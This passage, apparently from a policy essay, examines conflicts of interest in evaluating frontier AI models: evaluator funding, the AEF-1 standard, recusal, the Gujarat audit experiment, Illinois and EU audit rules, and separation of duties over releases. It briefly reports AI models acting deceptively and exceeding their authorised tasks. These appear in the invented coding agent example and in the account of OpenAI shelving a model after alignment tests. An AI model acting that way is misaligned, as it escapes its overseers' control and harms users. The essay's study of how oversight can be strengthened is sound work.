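METR's published rules contradict the payroll claim. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. But the donation rule doesn't cover outside investors, so it doesn't rule out the indirect route that Bass describes.

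Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to step aside under the same rules.

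According to these criticisms, investments favour passing a model, while fundraising and convictions may favour raising an alarm. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out. Someone who believes that AI is very dangerous but that Anthropic is unusually careful could easily be too harsh on a rival's model and too lenient on Anthropic's. Bak-Coleman makes an argument about structure and public trust, but doesn't identify a finding that was wrong because of these ties.

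### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Three of its requirements deal directly with stakes. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator (2.2). The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict of interest policy (2.3), and must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (2.4). The questions under 2.4 include whether any evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also disclose any shares a competitor holds in it.

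SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop AEF-1, states in every public report whether it received funding for the work. It also discloses other potential conflicts and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published in September, sets stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. The developer should not own or govern the evaluator's organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers could require evaluators to disclose professional and personal conflicts as well as financial ones, as financial auditing firms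 must.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, is a good example of how an evaluator can apply these rules. Transluce got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. It received nothing directly from the companies. As an organisation, it holds no shares in AI developers, and it does not accept money that would give a funder editorial control. It had done no paid evaluations when the policy was updated.

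Transluce's staff, board members and supervised contractors must report potential conflicts of interest if they carry out or oversee an evaluation. At a minimum, Transluce bars anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it from taking any part in evaluating its systems. The rule also covers interests held through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependent. For other conflicts, Transluce may recuse the person or have someone check their work more closely.

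The policy protects against personal stakes much better than against shared ones. A Transluce evaluator with no shares still works for an organisation that got almost a third of its 2025 revenue from donations by Anthropic employees. If those donors stopped giving after a harsh report, everyone at Transluce could be affected, and recusing one or two people would not help. Unrestricted donations give donors no formal say over findings, but staff may still worry about losing them. Publishing the percentages at least lets readers see how large this stake is.

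Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they donated, so the 6% and 32% figures exclude former employees and outside investors. The policy does not say how large a financial interest must be to count as significant. The minimum recusal rule covers only interests in the developer under evaluation, so an evaluator with a large holding in one company could work on a competitor's model unless Transluce decided to intervene.

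### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. In his reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he tests the standard against an invented case. A man leaves an AI developer, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father, an investor in the developer, funds the organisation through a charity. While the organisation is evaluating the developer, the sister offers the man a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

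The general requirement should cover at least one of them. A job offer from the developer is clearly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, so an evaluator who followed 2.4 in good faith would have to disclose it. But a general rule lets evaluators decide whether their own stakes are relevant, and it is harder to rationalize leaving out a stake when asked about it specifically.

The specific questions are weakest on employment. The checklist's question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a competitor, so someone who left last month can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The earlier job does not appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.

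He also points to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in the disclosure section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. The case supports his point about the checklist, but it also shows that an evaluator can disclose more than the checklist asks. It doesn't show whether the prospect of a job affected anyone's judgment.

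In a test quoted by Bak-Coleman, METR staff write down the full details of a potential conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This covers far more than current employment, though staff still have to imagine what the outsider would think. METR also tries to make job offers from AI labs less tempting. In its recruitment material, it describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top labs, but as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer.

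Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about conflicts involving evaluators' relatives, friends and colleagues. Transluce's minimum rule, which follows AEF-1's requirement for a conflict policy, would not cover shares owned by an evaluator's sister, because she is neither a partner nor a dependent. Transluce also asks staff to report other potential conflicts, so it might still learn about the shares, but it would then have to decide what to do about them.

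The objection about competitors is that an evaluator with ties to one may have a stake in finding danger. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose that ownership but doesn't forbid it. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts Goodfire among four good picks.

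Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. For example, Transluce's 32% figure would not include a donor who had invested early in Anthropic but never worked there. An evaluator could close this gap by asking large donors about their stakes and publishing the answers, though some donors might then give their money elsewhere.

Disclosure does less to answer his remaining objection, that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Every outside evaluator who hopes to be invited back has this stake, so readers learn little when one declares it. The Forum's September conditions include protection against retaliation and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Whether evaluators get that protection depends on who pays them and on the terms of their access.

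Several of the gaps would be easy to fix. The employment question could cover the past four years and include consulting, applications and job talks. The family question could ask about anyone whose loss would upset the evaluator. These changes would give the person running the evaluation information to act on without excluding anyone.

### Does disclosure protect the judgment?

Disclosure gives readers a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't change what the evaluator stands to gain. It could even make the bias worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking people to guess the value of coins in jars. The guessers saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, while their advisers could examine them closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were accurate, and others when the guesses were high.

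Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about the conflict and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, advisers earned more and guessers earned less.

The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or may feel free to give biased advice once they have warned the other person. An honest evaluator would not exaggerate on purpose, but might well become less careful about bias after filling in the disclosure form. An AI evaluator differs from these advisers because other experts can reread the transcripts and a bad verdict could damage the evaluator's reputation. The experiment shows that disclosure can backfire, but the size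 of its effect should not be applied to safety reports.

Even a cautious reader would not know how much to correct. In the earlier example with 24 real failures, a grader with a stake counted about 19, three fewer than a neutral one, which was enough for a pass. An executive who reads "19 failures" and a note that the grader owns shares can't tell whether to add three, add ten or change nothing. The grader can't supply the number either, because people can badly underestimate their own bias, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiment did.

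Later work gives a better reason to require disclosure. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments with real money in which advisers could choose whether to take on a conflict of interest. Advisers who had to disclose conflicts were more likely to avoid them. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, apparently because advisers liked being able to say they had nothing to declare. The researchers suggest that people dislike looking biased.

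Disclosure should work best on stakes that an evaluator can still avoid. Someone who knows in advance that a report will mention their consulting fee might turn it down, and someone approached about a job might postpone the discussion until the report is out. An evaluator who trained the model or worked for the developer last year can't change that. A disclosure rule is therefore more useful if the evaluation lead announces it when people join than if they hand out a form just before publication.

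### Recusal and divestment

Evaluators with a stake in the result can recuse themselves from the judgment or divest the stake. For an outside evaluator with a few shareholders on its staff, recusal is usually simpler. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) applies recusal to anyone the organisation considers to have a financial interest in the company under evaluation, without Transluce's condition that the interest be significant. For recusal to work, the colleague must also stay out of informal discussions, because an engineer who doesn't grade a transcript can still influence the grade by telling the grader over lunch that the deletion was harmless.

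If nearly everyone on a developer's coding agent team holds shares, recusing all of them leaves too few people to do the work, and recusing only those with the most shares still leaves graders who want the agent to pass. Divestment could help, and a stock market listing makes it easier. Employees may struggle to find a buyer before a listing, but can sell at the market price afterwards. They may owe tax, though, and companies often bar staff from selling for the first few months. Shares an employee has not yet fully earned are harder to deal with, but the developer could replace them with cash.

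Evaluators required to sell their shares in a developer should have to give up the gain. Putting the shares in a charitable fund removes the personal profit, but the evaluator may still care a lot about how much the charity receives. There is little point, though, in making evaluators sell every broad pension fund that contains a developer's shares. If 2% of a $100,000 pension were in the developer, a 5% drop in its shares would cost the evaluator $100. Transluce's definition of direct equity excludes such diversified funds.

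Neither method is much use against convictions, because an evaluator cannot sell a belief, and recusing everyone with strong views about AI risk would exclude many of the people who have thought hardest about it. Declaring convictions can at least help the lead avoid a team whose members all hold similar views.

### The cost of excluding experts

Many of the people who know the most about frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and many were paid partly in shares. Excluding them could cause more missed failures than it prevents. A good specialist with a bias about as large as the one in the auditor experiment would still find about 32 of the coding agent's 40 failures, and the model would fail the evaluation. A replacement with no shares but little knowledge of the software might find only 20, and the model would pass.

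On these numbers, the exchange would be worthwhile only if the replacement caught more than 80% of the failures. The case for exclusion gets stronger if the bias is larger or affects several steps. The interested team in the earlier example ended up with about 17 failures, so even the inexperienced replacement would have done slightly better, though not well enough to change the verdict.

Strict rules could also affect who applies for the job. If a developer made safety staff give up their shares but let the engineers who build models keep theirs, it would in effect be paying people to avoid safety work, unless it made up the difference in cash. An outside evaluator that rejected everyone with past ties to the industry might end up with more people who distrust the industry, and that conviction could bias their judgments in place of a financial stake.

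Bak-Coleman describes American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules that let an expert with a tie to a competing drug or device company join a panel's discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned. A safety team could adopt a similar compromise by letting a specialist who owns shares explain what a command did while a grader without a stake decides whether it was a serious failure. This protects only partly, because a specialist who wants a pass can influence the grader through the explanation. Written answers to narrow questions, such as "Could the company have restored these records?", would leave less room for this than a conversation about whether the transcript looks bad.

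The developer may need only a few independent specialists. Most of the 2,000 transcripts contain nothing alarming, and some of the failures are obvious. If 100 transcripts needed an expert and each took an hour, five specialists without a stake could grade them in two and a half working days. The developer would have to find and pay them, and someone without a stake would have to choose the 100 transcripts, since a team that wanted a pass could leave out the most damaging ones.

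## Who appoints and pays the evaluator

An outside evaluator who owns no shares in a developer may still depend on it for next year's work. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator and can hire someone else next time, the evaluator could lose a client by giving a harsh verdict.

Suppose a testing firm earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects four more years of work. If failing a model raised the chance of losing this client from 10% to 40%, the firm would lose $2.4 million in expected revenue (30% of $8 million), which is more than the fee for the current test. Requiring the same fee for a pass and a fail doesn't remove this stake, because the pressure comes from future contracts.

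The developer's choice also affects which evaluators stay in business. A developer can seek a favourable verdict without asking for one, by hiring a firm known for giving them. Lenient firms then get more work, even if everyone at those firms is sincere.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required certain high-polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm they hired and paid themselves. The auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported the results to the regulator, which could fine the plant or shut it down.

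This system had strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

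The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.

Engineering colleges also carried out *back-checks*, which are independent repeats of a random sample of an evaluator's judgments. The colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced and at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where one would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000,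 which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

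Readings just below a limit can be honest, since a plant may clean up only as much as the law requires, but then the back-checks would have bunched there too. For the invented coding agent, which fails at 21 counted failures, the equivalent range is 15 to 20. If many models' results fell in that range, a regulator would have reason to look closer, although developers who retrained each model until it just passed would produce the same pattern without any dishonesty.

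The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when a plant was under the new system. Better auditors therefore don't explain the improvement.

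Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More honest evaluation may not change an AI developer's behaviour much if failing has only minor consequences.

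### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues tested these changes as a single package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone back-checks the work. If a randomly assigned auditor's fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs, the auditor may still invent readings. And an auditor whom nobody checks can collect a higher fee without doing the work properly.

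The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under that system had been falling, but when accuracy pay began, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers did not randomise this change, so something else happening at the same time could have caused the jump. They also found tentative signs that auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, where the plant still chose and paid them.

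The Gujarat experiment is also better evidence about lying and skipped work than about motivated reasoning, which is the problem honest AI evaluators face. An auditor who writes down a chimney reading without measuring it knows that the number is invented. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the party under test should help with all three problems, because it removes a reason to want a particular answer. Paying evaluators for accuracy looks less promising against motivated reasoning. In Moore and colleagues' valuation experiment, agents who could earn a bonus for accurate private estimates still leaned towards their own side.

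### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict when the company that issues a bond pays for its rating. In an observational study described by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

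One would expect this if fees biased ratings, but nobody assigned the companies or the payment models at random. Companies that bring in more business may also be larger or harder to rate, and the two agencies may use different methods or have different information. The comparison can't show how the first agency's ratings would change if investors paid for them.

Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one credit rating agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Since both teams had the same employer, this is better evidence for separating judgment from sales than for changing who pays. The teams may also have differed in skill or in what they knew.

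### Four ways to pay for AI evaluation

An AI evaluation could get its money from the developer, from philanthropy, from a levy on all developers or from the government. Each arrangement leaves some stakes in place:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Main stakes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | Future contracts and access |
| Philanthropy pays | Usually the developer, by granting access | Future access and donors' approval |
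| A levy funds a common pool | The pool's managers | The managers' approval, and developers' influence over them |
| Government tests | The government | Political and national interests, and access if testing is voluntary |

Evaluators today are mostly funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They warn that evaluators who compete for developers' contracts could rubber-stamp models, and they see promise in having insurers or regulators pay instead. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate tests. But the researchers don't recommend any one funding arrangement yet, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

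When philanthropy funds an evaluation, the developer no longer pays the evaluator but can usually still choose who gets access, and donors can have stakes of their own. Evaluators also need computing power and access to models, which developers may supply as free credits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but treats credits as only partly under the evaluator's control because the provider can withdraw them. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may therefore still rely on it to run the tests.

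A levy comes closest to the Gujarat reform. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that leading developers pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They estimate that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million. Five companies would therefore raise $50 million to $250 million, compared with the £66 million a year that Brundage and colleagues report for UK AISI.

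Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, but suggest that the industry-led Frontier Model Forum provide the first money. If developers could stop contributing whenever they disliked the results, the nonprofit would have a reason to please them. A compulsory levy would reduce this problem. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge, since a developer that rents its computing power could pay far less than one that builds its own data centres.

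When a government tests an AI system, the developer neither appoints nor pays the evaluator. Governments can have stakes too, because they may want their own countries' AI companies to succeed or may be major customers of AI companies. They also need enough resources to run the tests themselves. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated test data, while Singapore and the UK led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

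More government testing may also achieve little unless it has consequences. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a second part of the Gujarat project, in which retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections at some plants, from two to four a year. The plants received more citations, but preliminary results showed no significant drop in pollution. The researchers thought too many steps still separated an inspection from a sanction.

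### How close is Illinois to Gujarat's old system?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) covers companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

Under Illinois law, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes an exception for the audit fee itself. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must disclose any conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*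 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer that fails to get the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

The developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whom to hire the following year, so the auditor still has a stake in winning the next contract. This way of appointing and paying auditors is very close to Gujarat's old system.

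Illinois also has weaker oversight of auditors than Gujarat's old system, which certified them and could strike them off. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) points out that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for AI auditors. Both Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have a stake in the growth of such a profession.

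But Illinois has some advantages over Gujarat. Outside experts will be able to read and criticise the redacted reports in Illinois, whereas Gujarat's regulator distrusted the audits and gave them only a cursory review. There are also few large AI developers, so an auditor that misses a serious problem could lose reputation very publicly. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation gives auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, but argue that recent US history shows it isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

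The Illinois audit is also limited to checking whether the developer complied with the law and its own published safety framework, not whether the model is safe. In the coding agent example, an auditor might confirm that the team applied its 1% rule without noticing that lenient grading and one-sided re-checks had hidden more than half of the failures.

Illinois's frontier AI safety law already lets the state agency that administers it charge large developers for a share of its costs. If lawmakers extended these charges to cover audit fees and let the agency choose auditors at random, Illinois would have two of the main parts of the Gujarat reform. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois can accept a federal regime as a substitute only if it includes audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, so a stronger state rule could also raise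 the standard that a federal regime must meet.

### The EU's rule on external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign the code to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt only if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

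Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that many developers had signed, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

As in Illinois, the company being tested appoints the evaluator. The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it rewards a company for not looking hard. A public body could reduce this problem by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and their availability, so that a company would have to explain why it had rejected all of them.

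### What makes AI harder than chimneys

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified evaluators. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist AI evaluation organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff in total, with perhaps 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and 21 to 50 at METR. These organisations also specialise, and it would make little sense to assign an expert on biological weapons to test a coding agent. If three organisations could do the job and one had a conflict of interest, only two would be left to choose between.

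Even a coin toss would stop the developer from picking the more lenient of the two. Better pay might also enlarge the pool over time. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, probably because the terms were good. But those auditors already had their certificates, while a new AI evaluator may need years of training. Evaluators also take time to learn a developer's systems, so assigning each one for two or three years might be better than holding a new draw for every model.

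A more serious obstacle is that AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure safety. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures. AI evaluators often disagree about which dangers to test and how to score the results, and Brundage and colleagues note that they often leave the criteria for passing unstated. Two evaluators could therefore honestly reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward them for agreeing with the back-checker, which could discourage them from raising an unusual but correct concern.

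Grading single transcripts is much closer to measuring pollution. The grades are in one way easier to check, because a transcript stays the same, while a chimney's emissions can change before someone measures them again.

A developer has good reason to worry about who sees an unreleased model, but if it can reject any evaluator drawn from the pool on security grounds, it can keep rejecting them until it gets one it likes. The pool's managers could instead clear evaluators in advance and hear the developer's objections before the draw. After that, the developer could reject the chosen evaluator only if new information emerged. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements.

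### Where to start

Random back-checks of transcript grades are probably the best part of the Gujarat package to try first. A developer could start them without a new law, a levy or an agreed test for the safety of a whole model. There is tentative evidence from Gujarat that they help even when the party under test still chooses and pays the auditor. Someone other than the developer or the original evaluator should choose the back-checker, who could otherwise have the same stake.

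Back-checks would also help regulators judge whether a larger reform is worthwhile. Everyone involved in the Gujarat system already suspected that its audits were unreliable, but it took back-checks to measure how many reports were false. The case for a levy would be much stronger if independent graders found that developer-paid evaluators missed many failures in the developer's favour, and weaker if they found few misses.

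The next step could be a small trial of random assignment. Several developers could agree on a set of cleared evaluators and pay equal flat fees into a pool. An outside body could then randomly split the developers' models into two groups. It would assign evaluators from the set at random in one group, and developers would choose their own evaluators in the other. Back-checks in both groups would show whether evaluators chosen by the developer missed more failures. With only a handful of models a year, the trial would need several years, or a large difference between the groups, to give a clear answer.

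## Who may inspect, publish and stop a release

Even if an evaluator owns no shares and draws a salary from a neutral fund, an honest failing verdict may not affect a release if the developer decides what the evaluator sees and who reads the report. *Separation of duties* means dividing a decision so that nobody who gains from a pass also controls the test, the verdict or the report. A developer can divide five powers over a release in this way: choosing what to examine, granting access to it, writing the verdict, publishing it and stopping the release.

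### Five powers over one release

Suppose the coding agent's product lead gets a bonus if the model is released on time. The lead holds one of the five powers, and neutral people who make no mistakes hold the other four. The 2,000 transcripts contain 40 real failures, so the model should fail.

If the lead chooses what to examine, the lead might limit the review to routine tasks because most customers will use the agent for those. Suppose 1,200 of 2,000 transcripts come from routine tasks, and 10 of those 1,200 contain failures. The evaluators would correctly report a failure rate of 0.83%, and the model would pass. They would never see the other 800 transcripts, where the failure rate is 3.75%.

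A lead who controls access could hand over all 2,000 transcripts but not the records of what each customer had allowed the agent to do. An agent that exceeded its permissions could then appear to be doing its job. If 22 of the 40 failures were recognisable only from those records, the evaluators would count 18, a failure rate of 0.9% instead of 2%. The lead wouldn't have to refuse the request for the records, because finding them takes an engineer's time and other work can easily be treated as more urgent before a release.

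If the lead wrote the verdict, they could accept the count of 40 and still explain it away. They might describe the failures in the summary as rare cases that the next update will fix, and an executive who read only the summary would approve the release.

A lead who controls publication could withhold the verdict from customers, regulators and other researchers without changing it. The lead could also delay the report until after the release, when a failing verdict would be much less useful to these groups.

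Finally, a lead who decides whether to stop the release could read an accurate, public report of a 2% failure rate and release the model anyway, but outsiders would at least know. People outside the team might never learn that a review had left out 800 transcripts, so having someone independent choose what to examine may be worth more than it seems.

Each of these decisions has a respectable reason behind it, so the lead could reach any of them through motivated reasoning without being dishonest.

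### Reporting lines and appeals

Within a company, an evaluator's independence depends heavily on who sets their pay, workload and chances of promotion. If the head of evaluation reports to the product lead, a separate job title gives little protection. The developer could instead have the head of evaluation report to an executive with no release targets, and require the board's approval to dismiss the head of evaluation or cut the evaluation budget.

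It also helps if a team that didn't build the model reviews the evidence. Anthropic has a group that stress-tests its safety arguments. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it received a draft of that group's review, along with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. Internal reviewers like these don't have to defend their own work, but they still face the company's deadline and usually own shares in it.

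Evaluators who think management has ignored a serious failure can appeal to someone higher up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, suggests making a senior employee formally responsible for responding to outside evaluators' findings, with the board or another oversight body above that person. Its examples are Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The paper acknowledges that the senior employee may have reasons to play down bad news. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is also one of its founders, and so presumably has a very large stake in the company's success. Directors can own shares too, which is a reason to appoint at least some who own none.

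An appeal is of little use if people expect to lose their jobs for making one. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling highly capable future AI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security. He said OpenAI accused him of leaking a document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that raising these concerns had not led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Requiring independent directors to approve the dismissal of anyone who has recently appealed to them would protect employees and help the company answer accusations of retaliation.

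### Independent validation in banks

Banks use mathematical models to estimate how much they could lose, and the traders who rely on these models often benefit when the estimates are low. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They told banks that the people who validate a model should generally not have built it, should not use it and should have no stake in whether it passes.

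The regulators wanted validators to provide what they called effective challenge, which depends on validators having the incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to get them fixed. The regulators accepted that a model's developers might be the best people to do some of the validation work, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically. A developer could validate the coding agent in the same way, with the agent's builders running some of the tests and someone else checking how they ran them.

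In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office was exceeding a limit on its estimated losses. It pressed the bank's separate model review group to quickly approve a new model for estimating them, and the group did. The new model cut the office's estimate of what it could lose on a bad day from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). JPMorgan's own task force later found that a spreadsheet behind the model had divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the trades look less risky. It also found some evidence that the pressure had hurried the review, and thought this might have made the group more willing to overlook flaws. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion, though the faulty model was only one of several causes.

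The review group had not built the model and did not trade with it, but it seems to have lacked the influence to say it needed more time. This is only one case, and cases in which validators prevent a disaster get much less attention. But a safety team facing a release date would be under similar pressure. A rule that only the safety team can shorten its own review would help.

### Boeing's authorised representatives

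The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, these authorised representatives knew the aircraft far better than FAA staff could, but Boeing paid them and its managers supervised them.

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), obtained a survey that Boeing had conducted in 2016, during the aircraft's certification. Of the representatives surveyed, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

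These figures don't show that any particular approval was wrong, but the committee also found that authorised representatives knew about an important simulator test and did not tell the FAA. In that test, years before the crashes, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

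Giving the final decision to a public body didn't solve the problem either. FAA employees told the committee that their managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's urging. In late 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each new representative and made it illegal for the manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the representatives' work.

Safety staff at an AI developer are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives were. Like those representatives, they work for the company whose product they assess, but they usually have no regulator on whose behalf they can refuse to sign.

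### A release that OpenAI stopped

People who work for a developer can still stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, which is also the problem with the invented coding agent.

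A developer can also impose conditions instead of withholding a model. At the start of that month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

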